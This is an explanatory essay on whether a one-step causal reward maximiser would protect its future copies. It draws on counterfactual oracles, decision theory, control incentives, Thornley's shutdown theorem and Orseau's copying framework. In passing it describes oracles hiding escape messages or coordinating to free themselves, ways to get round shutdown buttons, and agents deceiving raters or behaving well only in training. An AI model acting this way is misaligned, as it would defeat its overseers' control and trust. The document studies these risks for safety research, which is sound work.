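# Why a causal agent that maximises only its current reward need not protect its future copies

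## Where the question arose and the ideas it needs

A laboratory keeps an AI system on a sealed computer. A user types in one question and the system prints one answer. A program scores the answer, passes the score back as a reward, and shuts the system down. Tomorrow the laboratory will start a nearly identical system on the same machine and ask it a similar question. If today's system is capable enough to know all this, it could hide something in its answer to help tomorrow's system, such as a plea to whoever reads it or instructions for copying the system to an outside computer. Does it have any reason to do so?

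That depends on what the system's utility covers and on how the system works out the consequences of its choices. Utility is the quantity whose expected value an agent maximises when it chooses. A system whose utility today is only today's reward is a one-step agent, called a "current timestep maximizer" in the discussions where the idea came up. Its successors are all later versions of it, whether the same system at its next step (here, tomorrow), a restarted instance or a copy. In 2019 a few people discussing question-answering AI systems online came to think that a one-step agent has no reason to preserve, copy or free its successors, provided that it reasons about consequences in a strictly causal way. In the same conversation, people raised doubts about this condition and about what "one step" means.

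The claim runs against a common expectation in AI safety that an agent with a goal is likely to pursue power, because power makes almost any goal easier to reach. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) summarise this expectation in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* and attribute it to Omohundro. Staying in existence, or having copies that do, is an obvious kind of power. If the claim holds, the expectation does not apply to causal agents that maximise only their current reward, however capable they are.

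### Reward, timesteps and episodes

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to choose actions that bring it a high reward. The reward is a number that the system receives from an outside person or program, and the designers intend it to reflect how satisfied they are. It becomes the system's utility only if the system actually chooses actions to maximise it. In each timestep, the system acts, then receives an observation and a reward. An episode is a series of timesteps over which the rewards add up, and the designers reset the system when it ends.

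Cohen and colleagues write $r_{(i,j)}$ for the reward at timestep $j$ of episode $i$, a number between 0 and 1, and give every episode $m$ timesteps, which they count from zero. At timestep $j$ their agent follows the course of action that maximises the expected value of

$$r_{(i,j)} + r_{(i,j+1)} + \dots + r_{(i,m-1)}.$$

The sum includes no reward from episode $i+1$. If $m = 1$, the sum has one term and the agent is a one-step agent. Their own agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is in a sealed room with a human operator, and the episode ends when the operator leaves. Nothing BoMAI writes can affect the outside world until the operator has given every reward in the sum. BoMAI is a theoretical agent that nobody could run, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many rival models of the world.

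A discount factor is another way to shorten an agent's horizon. It is a number γ from 0 to 1, and the agent multiplies each reward by γ once for every step of delay, so it maximises $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$. With γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away counts for about 73% as much as the same reward now. With γ = 0, every reward after $r_0$ drops out, which again gives a one-step agent.

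Discounting and episode boundaries are different devices, though people easily confuse them. In the comments on Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019), evhub pointed out that the discount factor in current reinforcement learning applies only between steps within an episode, and that the end of the episode is a strict cut-off. Wei Dai asked why not also set the per-step factor to zero, to be safe.

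### The counterfactual oracle

In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) start by observing that even a perfectly boxed oracle can affect the world through the people who read its answers and act on them. A skilled enough oracle might get people to release it through manipulation, bribery, blackmail or a show of benevolence. The paper assumes the worst case, in which at least one possible output, *e*, would eventually lead to the oracle's release, and release brings the highest possible reward. A reward-maximising oracle would then print *e*.

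Switching the oracle off before anybody reads its answer removes its incentive to print *e*. It also removes any incentive to print one answer rather than another, because all answers then earn the same reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the counterfactual oracle to restore the incentive to be accurate without restoring the incentive to escape.

1. A user asks for the value of some measurable quantity F, for instance a company's share price in three months.
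2. The oracle outputs a number *o*.
3. With some small probability an erasure event E occurs.
4. If E does not occur, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and the operators shut it down. Only then do they read *o*.
5. If E does occur, nobody ever reads *o*. An automated system waits until the true value of F is known, compares it with *o*, and pays a reward R that is higher the closer the two are.

Write $I_E$ for a variable that equals 1 when the erasure happens and 0 when it does not. The reward is then $R' = I_E \times R$. For R one can take a proper scoring rule, a formula whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its true expectation; the familiar example is $-(F-o)^2$. The oracle's expected reward for answering *o* is

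$$P(E) \times \mathbb{E}\left[-(F-o)^2 \mid E\right],$$

and the best answer is $o = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the value to expect for F when nobody sees the prediction. The probability of erasure multiplies the score of every answer alike, so even a very small probability leaves their ranking as it was. The escape message *e* has lost its attraction, because in every case where a person might read it and obey, the oracle's reward already stands at zero. All this presupposes that the oracle cannot tamper with the automated scorer.

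Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the scheme on a toy problem. A small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, had to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the company made its ordinary profit. If the prediction was published, the company made 70% of its ordinary profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company with an ordinary profit of 6 and a published prediction of 6 therefore made 7.8. The network learned only from cases where nobody saw the prediction. Its error fell to zero in those cases but not in the published ones, as expected of a system that predicts what would happen if nobody saw its predictions. A network that learned from published predictions could have predicted 10.5 for the same company and been correct, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The experiment illustrates what a network learns from this reward, but the network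 had no way to escape and no later oracle to help.

Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the design lets users start another oracle as soon as the last has shut down. They also warn that, after an erasure, the users must not put the same question to a second oracle. The first might foresee that they will, and its best answer would then describe a world in which people have read the second oracle's prediction. This problem can arise even if the first oracle has no interest in the second's success.

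Armstrong and O'Rourke explicitly assume that the tasks are episodic, which keeps one oracle from working on behalf of the next. They describe what could happen without this assumption in a companion design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which may only choose from a short list of harmless answers. If its utility ran over many questions, it could give a series of answers that are each harmless but together form a dangerous message. Two separate oracles could do the same. Suppose a question has 1,024 possible answers and the users ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If nobody can check the first half until the second has arrived, both rewards are still undecided when the users combine the halves, and each oracle stands to gain from a joint message that frees them both. An oracle whose reward still depends on what a later oracle does therefore has an ordinary causal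 motive to coordinate with it, even though its utility covers only its own answer.

One reader challenged the same assumption with a simple plan in which the oracle answers every question with the same escape message, K. However often erasures happen, somebody will eventually read K, and the oracle will collect its maximal reward. The reply was that this plan requires an oracle that optimises for the long term, because the episode ends before anyone reads K. The designers choose the oracle's utility, so in theory they can make it episodic and, if the oracle needs training, train it episodically too.

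An oracle can thus be rewarded only for unread answers without having its utility limited to one episode, and vice versa. *underspecification of oracle ai*, a post about oracles that learn from historical data, likewise treats the choice between predicting the real world and predicting a counterfactual one as one of several design choices. An oracle may not even need a utility function. The researcher Paul Christiano asked whether a plain sequence predictor would do, and Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, replied that the counterfactual part of the design can be kept with such a predictor. The argument about successors concerned the version that maximises reward.

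### The exchange of 2019

Michaël Trazzi discussed the design in a post that year. He considered its biggest assumption to be that the AI is concerned only with the reward for the current timestep. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent agent would understand that, after its shutdown, an almost identical version of itself will probably face a similar question. If it wants future versions to succeed at the task, it should still want to escape. The erasure scheme doesn't remove this motive, because it removes only the reward that the present version could get from escaping.

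He also worried that the oracle might stumble on a message that persuades its readers to release it, or one that contains the source code of a new version. The oracle earns a reward only when an erasure occurs, which is rare, so early on it spends most of its time exploring. Shutting it down does not stop people from reading what it has already printed. A commenter granted that nothing in the design rules out such messages, but saw no pressure that would push the oracle towards them and thought the odds of hitting on one at random were infinitesimal.

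Trazzi's argument about future versions depends on the agent wanting its later versions to succeed. One commenter asked why it must want this, "given that we get to choose the AI's value function", and suggested making the agent act-based instead. An act-based agent chooses each act on that act's own merit, not to serve a distant goal. On this view, the shutdown is a roundabout way to make the system maximise reward in the current timestep. The designers could write that into the reward function directly, so the shutdowns and zero rewards are over-engineering.

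Elsewhere in the discussion, a sceptic asked why everyone assumed the operators could shut the oracle down, when it might quietly transfer or preserve itself first. Another participant asked whether the sceptic meant an oracle with preferences that span episodes, and conceded that making sure an oracle has no such preferences "may be a hard problem". The act-based reply is a good answer to Trazzi if designers can choose the utility function, but nobody in the exchange showed that they can.

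Another commenter thought that choosing the utility function was not enough. This person wrote that Trazzi's worry is real for an agent that uses functional or updateless decision theory. For the approach to work, the agent seems to need causal decision theory "or something similar". Such an agent does not automatically want future versions to succeed, and it does not expect past versions to have acted to release it.

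### What the decision theories are

A decision theory is a rule for ranking acts, given what an agent believes and values. The leading theories rank acts the same way in most everyday choices but differently in Newcomb's problem.

A predictor with a good record sets out two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the chooser would take both. The predictor has now left. Should the chooser take only the opaque box or both?

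Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The chooser cannot now change what is in the opaque box. Let *q* be the probability that it contains the million. Taking only the opaque box is worth $1,000,000 × *q*, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000. CDT therefore recommends taking both, which is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is.

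Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is evidence that the million is there. The expected value is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. With these payoffs, EDT favours taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. EDT weighs outcomes by $P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{act})$, while CDT weighs them by $P(\text{outcome} \mid do(\text{act}))$, where *do* means setting the act directly and observing what follows.

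Researchers often draw the causal facts of such a case as a causal influence diagram. A square stands for the agent's decision, circles for events outside its control, and a diamond for its utility. An arrow into a circle or a diamond marks a causal influence, and an arrow into the square marks something the agent knows when it decides. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the prediction to the contents of the box and another from the contents to the payoff, but none runs from the decision to the prediction. CDT evaluates each possible decision by setting the square to it and following the arrows forward.

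The blog post *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* defines the operation precisely for a causal model written as a system of equations. To set a variable V to the value v, one gives V that value and deletes every equation with V on its left-hand side, which are the equations that specify what V depends on. Without them, the act carries no information about its own causes, so a chooser who imagines taking one box learns nothing about what the predictor foresaw.

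Under functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. If the predictor made its forecast by working through the agent's own procedure, the procedure's output determines both the forecast and the act, so an FDT agent takes one box. An EDT agent does the same for a different reason, because it takes into account any correlation between its act and the world, whereas an FDT agent considers only what depends on its procedure. Philosophers generally regard the theory poorly. *On Functional Decision Theory* grew out of a referee's report, written for a philosophy journal, on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. The referee recommended major revisions, the editors rejected the paper, and the referee considers the account both mistaken and badly argued for its audience.

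Updateless decision theory (UDT) is closely related. The agent chooses a whole policy, a plan for what to do in every situation it might meet, and judges it by how the world goes if it has that policy. The commenter who told Trazzi that the approach needs CDT pointed him to an earlier discussion of this under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, where Michael Cohen had posted BoMAI earlier in 2019. A reply there explains that an updateless agent differs from other agents in not assuming that its choice of policy affects the world only through its actions, because another agent may be able to simulate it perfectly and respond to the policy the simulation reveals.

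The discussion that led to this reply began with a question very close to Trazzi's: could BoMAI in episode 117 realise that it is in a game with the BoMAI of episodes 116 and 118, and trade rewards with them acausally, that is, without any of them influencing another? The first response was a single sentence, "BoMAI is a causal decision theorist."

### Trazzi's agreement and his remaining doubt

Trazzi changed his mind after reading the thread and agreed that an optimal CDT agent will not think about future versions of itself. In reply to the act-based suggestion, he wrote that a CDT agent which optimises the reward for one step, a special case of an act-based agent, would neither care about its future versions nor want to escape. He meant an agent that is already optimal and already has this utility, and he doubted that training an oracle in the way the design describes could produce one.

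Trazzi worried that an oracle that learns as it goes would receive a reward of 0 for nearly every answer, good or bad, and real feedback only in the rare erasures. Learning would be extremely slow, and the zeros might teach it the wrong thing. If erasures were about as rare as random escape messages, the oracle might well produce an escape message before it had learned much. Someone suggested skipping the learning step whenever there was no erasure, and Trazzi agreed that this would solve the problem of the misleading zeros. That September, Wei Dai restated the design along these lines, so that an erasure means the current episode has been selected for training. Among the open problems he listed was that training might produce a model that optimises for something other than its loss on the current episode.

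Trazzi's other remaining doubt was about the shutdown. He shared the intuition that shutting a system down after each answer makes its task episodic, but he could not see how this rule produces a current-timestep maximiser. He wrote that the limit has to be in the system's reward or utility function for it really to be one. The operators impose the shutdown on the system, and if they reset everything at each timestep, the system has no information from which to infer that a shutdown may be coming.

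## The case that a one-step causal agent is indifferent to its successors

Trazzi came to accept that an optimal CDT agent with a one-step reward would not care about its future versions. Nobody in the exchange wrote the argument out in full. It has three premises, from which two conclusions follow:

1. At timestep $t$, the agent's utility is the reward $r_t$ and nothing else.
2. The agent reasons causally, so it picks the act $a$ that maximises $\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid do(a)]$.
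3. What happens to the agent's successors has no causal effect on $r_t$.
4. Therefore, two acts with the same effect on $r_t$ have the same expected utility, even if one leaves a thousand successors running and the other leaves none.
5. Therefore, the agent has no preference between those two acts.

The algebra is short. Let $N$ stand for everything that happens to the successors: how many there are, where they run and how long they last. For each act, the agent has some joint probability for $r_t$ and $N$, and its expected utility is

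$$\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid do(a)] = \sum_r \sum_n r \, P(r_t = r, N = n \mid do(a)) = \sum_r r \, P(r_t = r \mid do(a)).$$

Summing over $n$ removes $N$ from the formula, so the agent's ranking of acts doesn't depend on $N$, even if the agent knows exactly how each act would change it. Its indifference therefore doesn't come from ignorance or short foresight, and making the agent more intelligent will not remove it.

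The argument depends on the premise that successors have no causal effect on $r_t$. If a successor could influence the current reward, an act that changed $N$ might also change $r_t$, and the agent would have an ordinary reason to care about $N$. The premise fails for Armstrong and O'Rourke's pair of oracles, which each answer half of a question and then wait for a joint score. It holds when the agent receives its reward, with no later revision, before any successor acts.

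Suppose an oracle is choosing between three answers. The first is a plain forecast, which has an expected reward of 0.80 and leaves a 10% chance that somebody will run a successor. The second adds a request to copy the system, which keeps the expected reward at 0.80 but raises the chance of a successor to 60%. The third contains a long, persuasive request that crowds out part of the forecast, so the expected reward drops to 0.79 while the chance of a successor rises to 99%. A one-step causal agent has no preference between the first two answers, because their expected rewards are equal, and it rejects the third because its expected reward is 0.01 lower, even though that answer makes a successor nearly certain.

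### Control incentives

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this result in *MONA*, using causal influence diagrams. The paper is about training AI systems on immediate rewards. These can include an overseer's approval, which is a judgement made now of how useful an action will be later. The theorem concerns what an agent whose objective is immediate reward has reason to influence.

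The argument relies on the instrumental control incentive, a concept that Everitt and others introduced in 2021. Roughly, an agent has an incentive to control a variable X if it could get a higher utility by controlling X directly. A diagram with a single decision admits a control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node.

Suppose a farmer decides how much to irrigate, and the farmer's utility is the harvest. Irrigation affects soil moisture, which affects the harvest, so the farmer has an incentive to control moisture. Rainfall also affects the harvest, but the farmer's decision does not affect rainfall. The irrigation may also leave a puddle on the neighbour's land, but the puddle does not affect the harvest, so the farmer has no incentive to make it larger or smaller. A one-step agent's successors are like the puddle, because the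 agent's action may affect them but they do not affect its current reward. It therefore has no incentive to protect or harm them.

Farquhar and colleagues compare two diagrams. In both, the action $a_i$ leads to a state $s_i$, and that state leads to later states $s_{i+1}, \dots, s_T$, each with its own reward. In the diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning, all the rewards from step $i$ onwards are utility nodes. In the diagram for the one-step objective, the only utility nodes are the immediate reward $r_i^I$ and the approval $r_i^A$, both of which belong to step $i$. Theorem 3.1 states the consequence:

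- When it takes action $a_i$, an ordinary agent has a control incentive on all of $s_i, \dots, s_T$ and $r_i, \dots, r_T$.
- An agent with the one-step objective has a control incentive on $s_i$, $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$, but on none of $s_{i+1}, \dots, s_T$ or $r_{i+1}, \dots, r_T$.

The proof traces paths from the action to the utility nodes. For the ordinary agent, the path $a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j$ ends at a utility node for every later step $j$, so the agent has an incentive on everything along it. For the one-step objective, every path to a utility node passes through the current state $s_i$ and ends at either the immediate reward or the approval. The later states and rewards are still consequences of the action, but they are not utility nodes and do not lead to any.

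The next state $s_{i+1}$ includes whether the system is still running, so the theorem directly covers that kind of successor. To cover copies, one can add a node for "a copy is running on another computer". The action may well influence this node, but no path leads from it to the current reward, so the test gives the same result.

The theorem is firmer when it rules out an incentive than when it allows one. An arrow means only that one thing can influence another, so a path allows an incentive without fixing its size. If there is no path, there is no incentive, whatever numbers are put into the diagram, so nobody has to estimate how valuable a successor might be. The result depends on the diagram being right, and one overlooked arrow from a successor back to the current reward would undo it. The test also covers only causal arrows, so it cannot detect a motive that comes from a mere correlation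 between the agent's choice and somebody else's.

An agent that is indifferent to its successors can still have a reason to deceive people today. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the agent has an incentive to manipulate the source of the approval, for instance by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well.

### What a successor is worth to a more patient agent

An agent that counts later rewards is in a different position, and the discount factor γ determines how different. Suppose that paying 1 unit of reward now raises by $p$ the chance that a successor exists and earns 1 unit at every later step, for ever. If the agent counts the successor's reward as its own, the payment is worth

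$$p(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots) = \frac{p\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

The agent pays if this value exceeds 1, which happens when $\gamma > 1/(1+p)$. If the payment raises the chance of existence from 0 to 1 ($p = 1$), any γ above 0.5 is enough. If it raises the chance by only 20 percentage points ($p = 0.2$), γ must exceed 5/6. With γ = 0, the value is zero, so the agent never pays.

The same formula gives the highest price the agent would pay:

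| Discount factor γ | Highest price if p = 1 | Highest price if p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 19.8 |

An agent with γ = 0.1 refuses to give up 1 unit of reward to guarantee a successor, but it would give up 0.1. If it could protect the successor without sacrificing any reward, it would always do so. This preference disappears only at γ = 0. A very small γ is also a weak safeguard if rewards have no upper limit. With γ = 0.001 and a successor that would earn 10,000 units per step, the agent would give up about 10 units now. Wei Dai's suggestion to set the per-step factor to zero, in addition to the cut-off at the end of the episode, therefore removes a preference that a small factor only weakens.

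### Thornley's theorem on patience and shutdown

The example assumes a particular stream of rewards. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves a more general result that doesn't depend on exponential discounting. The result applies to agents that can influence whether somebody presses their shutdown button. Since the same system at its next step counts as a successor, an agent that prevents its own shutdown protects a successor.

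Thornley describes a course of events by how far the agent achieves its goals at each timestep. The sequence ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ means a utility of 6 at the first step and 2 at the second, followed by shutdown at the third. An agent is minimally patient if, in at least one case, it would accept less utility at an earlier step to get more at a later one. Formally, there must be some starting sequence, some amount $e > 0$ and some multipliers $k$ and $l$ such that the agent would give up $e$ earlier to gain $ke$ later, and would refuse an extra $e$ earlier if that meant losing $le$ later.

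The theorem also assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and complete (it can compare any two options), that they don't depend on what else is on offer, and that they depend only on the utility at each step and the time of shutdown. Under these assumptions, for every trade of the kind just described, the agent will sacrifice utility at an earlier step to prevent a later shutdown, or sacrifice it to cause one, or do both.

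The proof compares a course of events that continues with one that is the same up to some point and then ends in shutdown. Suppose the agent prefers to continue. Because it is patient, it prefers giving up $e$ now and gaining $ke$ later to continuing as before. By transitivity, it also prefers this trade to shutdown, so it will accept the loss of $e$ to keep running. If the agent prefers shutdown, the mirror image of the argument applies, and if it is indifferent, both conclusions follow.

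Thornley illustrates this with an agent whose goal is to discover facts. To be of much use, it should prefer discovering 101 facts at step 2 to discovering 50 at step 1. It should also be indifferent between being shut down at step 2 and discovering nothing at step 2 before being shut down at step 3. Together, these preferences imply that it would give up all 50 facts at step 1 to avoid shutdown at step 2. A more patient agent would give up more, because a smaller gain later makes up for the same loss now. We therefore can't rely on such losses alone to keep a patient agent from interfering with its button.

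A one-step agent never accepts a lower current reward in exchange for a later one, so it is not even minimally patient and Thornley's theorem does not apply to it. This alone does not prove that the agent is indifferent. But another of Thornley's conditions is that an agent indifferent between two outcomes is also indifferent to any shift of probability from one to the other. Under that condition, an agent that doesn't mind whether it is running at the next step has no preference between blocking the shutdown button, leaving it alone and pressing it.

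Thornley also argues that this kind of indifference must be rare in a useful agent. Suppose the fact-finding agent can discover 0 to 5 facts in either a short or a long life, and prefers more facts to fewer in both. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, it can be indifferent between the two lives in at most 6 of these pairs.

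A one-step agent that counts only the facts it discovers at the current step has exactly those 6 ties, one for each number of facts from 0 to 5. These ties are enough to make it indifferent to shutdown, because if an act prolongs its life without changing the number of facts it discovers now, the agent ranks the longer life equal to the shorter one. An agent that also counts later facts would expect to discover more of them in the longer life.

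Thornley mentions impatient agents as a promising route to agents that people can shut down, but warns that every degree of impatience means losing some usefulness or some willingness to be shut down. Thornley expects an agent with no patience at all to get little done.

Long-run reward gives a patient agent a motive to stay in existence, but other motives can outweigh it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that an agent may have several goals at once, including respect for what people want. Survival can serve one of these goals without serving all of them together. This objection does not affect the result for one-step agents, because they have no such motive to survive.

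### Which copies count as the agent's future

The discounting example assumed that the agent counts its successor's reward as its own. This is natural if the successor is the same system a moment later, but less obvious if it is a copy on another machine. In *The Multi-Slot Framework*, Orseau (2014) studied agents that must choose whether to be moved or copied. Each agent sits in a slot, analogous to a robot body, and the environment can copy agents into other slots or delete them.

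Once an agent can have copies, "its future rewards" can mean more than one thing, so Orseau defines several kinds of agent. A copy-centred agent gives equal weight to the futures of all its direct copies. This could mean that it cares about all of them, or that it expects to become one of them but doesn't know which. A slot-centred agent values only the future of whichever agent occupies one particular slot.

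In the simplest test, the agent can stay in its slot for a reward of $R'$ or move to another slot for a reward of $R$. The copy-centred agent moves whenever $R$ exceeds $R'$. The slot-centred agent never moves, however large $R$ is, because the reward would arrive in a slot whose future it does not value.

In a second test, the agent can again stay for $R'$. If it accepts the alternative, the environment copies it into another slot, where the copy receives $R$. The original receives nothing, and the environment then deletes it. The slot-centred agent always refuses. The copy-centred agent accepts only if

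$$R > R' \times \frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

This condition follows from comparing two policies. An agent that always refuses gets $R'$ at every step, which is worth $R'/(1-\gamma)$. Let $V$ be the value of always accepting. Half the weight goes to the copy, which gets $R$ and then faces the same choice, and half goes to the original, which gets nothing. So $V = \tfrac{1}{2}(R + \gamma V)$, which gives $V = R/(2-\gamma)$. Accepting is better when $R/(2-\gamma)$ exceeds $R'/(1-\gamma)$.

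The agent demands more than 11 times $R'$ when γ = 0.9, more than 3 times $R'$ when γ = 0.5, and more than twice $R'$ when γ = 0. The factor of 2 that remains at γ = 0 arises because only one of two equally weighted copies receives the reward, so it is not a sign of self-preservation. If the environment left the original alone, and both agents went on to face the same choice, the agent would still demand more than $2R'$ at every value of γ. The threat of deletion adds a further $R' \times \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, the value of receiving $R'$ at every later step. This is the same expression as in the discounting example with $p = 1$, and it equals zero when γ = 0.

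A one-step agent in Orseau's framework is therefore indifferent to the deletion of the original, as the argument predicts, but not to the copying, which happens before the current reward arrives and determines who receives it. The premise that successors have no effect on $r_t$ has to exclude cases like this one.

Orseau's learning agents behave more oddly. AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns about its environment by weighing every computable hypothesis, accepts copying with deletion whenever $R$ exceeds $R'$. It never expects to be the one the environment deletes. Orseau asks whether this is an anthropic bias, a distortion that arises because only survivors remain to learn. A slot-centred learning agent that knows it is in a world of copying and deletion, but knows nothing about slots, chooses to be copied again if it has always been copied and declines if it never has.

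Orseau compares this with a person who goes to sleep and wakes as two people, one in a blue room with $100,000 and the other in a red room, where somebody painlessly kills them. Someone who had done this a thousand times and always woken in the blue room might well accept the deal again. According to the abstract of *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents* (2014), Orseau's companion paper, such decisions depend on what the agents believe their futures will be, and those beliefs depend on how their value function is defined. So even an agent that cares about later rewards will protect its copies only if it counts their rewards as its own. For a one-step agent, whether it counts them matters only for copies that exist before the current reward arrives.

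### Two conditions against two motives

The derivation used both a one-step utility and causal reasoning, and each removes a different motive for helping successors.

| | Causal reasoning (CDT) | Correlational reasoning (EDT, FDT, UDT) |
|---|---|---|
| **One-step reward** | No motive to help successors | Reciprocity: if this version helps the next, the last version probably helped this one |
| **Long-run reward** | Investment: successors earn reward that the agent counts | Both investment and reciprocity |

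A causal agent that maximises only its current reward has no reason to give up any of it so that its successors will exist, because with γ = 0 their rewards add nothing to its utility. A long-run causal agent that counts its successors' rewards does have such a reason, and the discounting example shows how much reward it would give up.

Causal reasoning removes the motive to reciprocate, which even an agent with no interest in tomorrow's reward can have. Suppose yesterday's version of a system could have left the door of its box unlocked, and an unlocked door would let today's version earn more. If all the versions reason alike, a version that unlocks the door for the next one probably finds its own door open. An agent that takes this correlation into account may therefore help its successor for the sake of its own current reward. A CDT agent treats yesterday's act as settled. Unlocking the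 door for tomorrow's version doesn't affect whether its own door is open, so the agent gains nothing by helping.

Trazzi's worry that an oracle might want its future versions to succeed at the task combined two motives, investment and reciprocity. The reply that designers choose the utility function addresses investment, and the reply that the agent must use CDT addresses reciprocity. An agent that meets only one of these conditions, maximising only its current reward or using CDT, may still have a reason to help its successors.

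### What indifference does not rule out

The one-step agent will not give up any current reward to keep itself running afterwards, or to stop itself from running. It is indifferent to its successors, which is different from wanting to be shut down. An agent that wanted to be shut down would give up some reward to bring it about, and Thornley classes such agents as shutdown-seeking.

Indifference also doesn't make an agent cooperative. Thorstad lists four things that Soares and colleagues asked of a "corrigible" agent in 2015: it should tolerate or assist attempts to correct or shut it down, avoid deceiving its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' control as the system changes. A one-step agent has no motive to repair a safety measure, such as a broken shutdown button, or to preserve the programmers' control unless somebody rewards it for doing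 so during the current step. It also has a reason to deceive its programmers whenever a lie would raise its current reward.

An indifferent agent may still help create a successor. In the example with three answers, the polite request to copy the system had no effect on the reward. If the request pleased the scorer and raised the expected reward from 0.80 to 0.81, the agent would include it for that reason alone, and people might then make the copy. The agent would also erase a successor's memory if it needed the disk space to increase its current reward slightly.

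When two actions earn the same reward, the argument can't be used to predict which one the agent will choose, so a formal definition of an agent needs a rule for breaking ties. In the paper that defines the multi-slot framework, Orseau breaks ties in favour of the action that comes first in lexicographical order. Suppose a one-step agent with this rule has two equally rewarded actions called "copy" and "wait". It makes the copy, because C comes before W. If a programmer renames the actions "replicate" and "pause", the agent pauses instead, so either choice is consistent with complete indifference.

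In a real system, exact ties would be rare, and small differences in expected reward would usually determine which action the agent takes. These differences would have no systematic connection with what helps a successor, so something as complicated as an escape is unlikely to happen by chance, as the commenter who replied to Trazzi supposed. Simpler outcomes could easily happen, such as a system leaving a copy of its memory on a disk because it has no reason to delete it.

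Small chances also add up. If each of 10,000 successive systems had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing an act that frees its successor, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 63%.

Farquhar and colleagues' method removes the incentive for multi-step plans, but they state that it does not guarantee that the agent will never carry one out, even with perfect optimisation. An agent might take the first step of such a plan because that step earns a high reward by itself, and then be in a position to take the next.

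They give a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total reward of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91. The short-sighted agent does better by luck, and could also do worse by luck. They think a short-sighted agent is highly unlikely to come across a harmful long-term plan by accident, and is far less dangerous than an agent that searches for one. This is a judgement about how rare such plans are in the real world, which they do not claim to have proved.

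Designers could break the ties by giving the agent a slight aversion to acts that preserve or free its successors. Thornley considers a similar proposal for shutdown buttons and sees two dangers. A patient agent might find an opportunity good enough to outweigh the aversion. The aversion may also be too narrow, because designers can train the agent to avoid particular methods of interference without knowing whether it will avoid others.

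The problem of strength largely disappears for a one-step agent. The agent gives no weight to its successor's future, so even the slightest aversion is enough to break a tie, though not to outweigh a larger gain in current reward. The problem of narrowness remains, because no simple formula covers all the ways Thornley lists of getting round a shutdown button. These include misleading arguments, threats, decoy buttons and creating new versions that do not respond to the button.

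## The objection from correlated choices and uncertainty about the step

An agent rewarded only for the current step has no motive to invest in its successors. In *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger argue that this is not enough to make the agent behave as if only the current step mattered. The agent may treat its own choice as a sign of what its predecessors chose, or it may not know which step it is in. A causal agent doesn't treat its choices as signs, but it can still behave unexpectedly if it doesn't know which step it is in.

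### The button game

Xu and Hubinger imagine a row of agents, one per step, each with a button. Pressing it gives the agent a reward of +1 and the agent at the next step −10, while refraining changes nothing. They want agents that reliably press. An agent that refrains accepts less reward now so that there will be more later, and they see the same pattern in a system that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals afterwards.

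A patient causal agent also counts the next agent's reward, weighted by $\gamma$. It values pressing at $1 - 10\gamma$, so it refrains if $\gamma$ is above 0.1. A one-step causal agent presses. Let $p$ be the probability that its predecessor pressed. The agent expects $1 - 10p$ if it presses and $-10p$ if it refrains, so pressing is better by 1 whatever $p$ is. If all the agents reason this way, every agent after the first gets $1 - 10 = -9$, whereas each would have got 0 if they had all refrained.

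This difference of 9 matters to agents that take correlations into account. Xu and Hubinger describe a deal that each agent would like to make with its predecessor: "I refrain if and only if you did." Nobody has to propose the deal, because the agents reason alike and know that they do, so each can take its own choice as a sign of what its predecessor chose. Cooperating because similar reasoners will probably make the same choice is called superrationality.

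Suppose an EDT agent believes there is a probability $q$ that its predecessor made the same choice it does. Pressing is then worth $1 - 10q$ and refraining is worth $-10(1-q)$, so refraining is better when $q > 0.55$.

| Probability q that the predecessor chose alike | Value of pressing | Value of refraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −4 | −5 |
| 0.55 | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| 0.7 | −6 | −3 |
| 1 | −9 | 0 |

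The game has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with the predecessor as the predictor. If an agent can gain $g$ for certain and has $L$ at stake on the other party's choice, the threshold for refraining is $\tfrac{1}{2} + g/2L$. This is 55% for the button and 50.05% for Newcomb's boxes. For a given $g$, an agent with more at stake will refrain at a weaker correlation.

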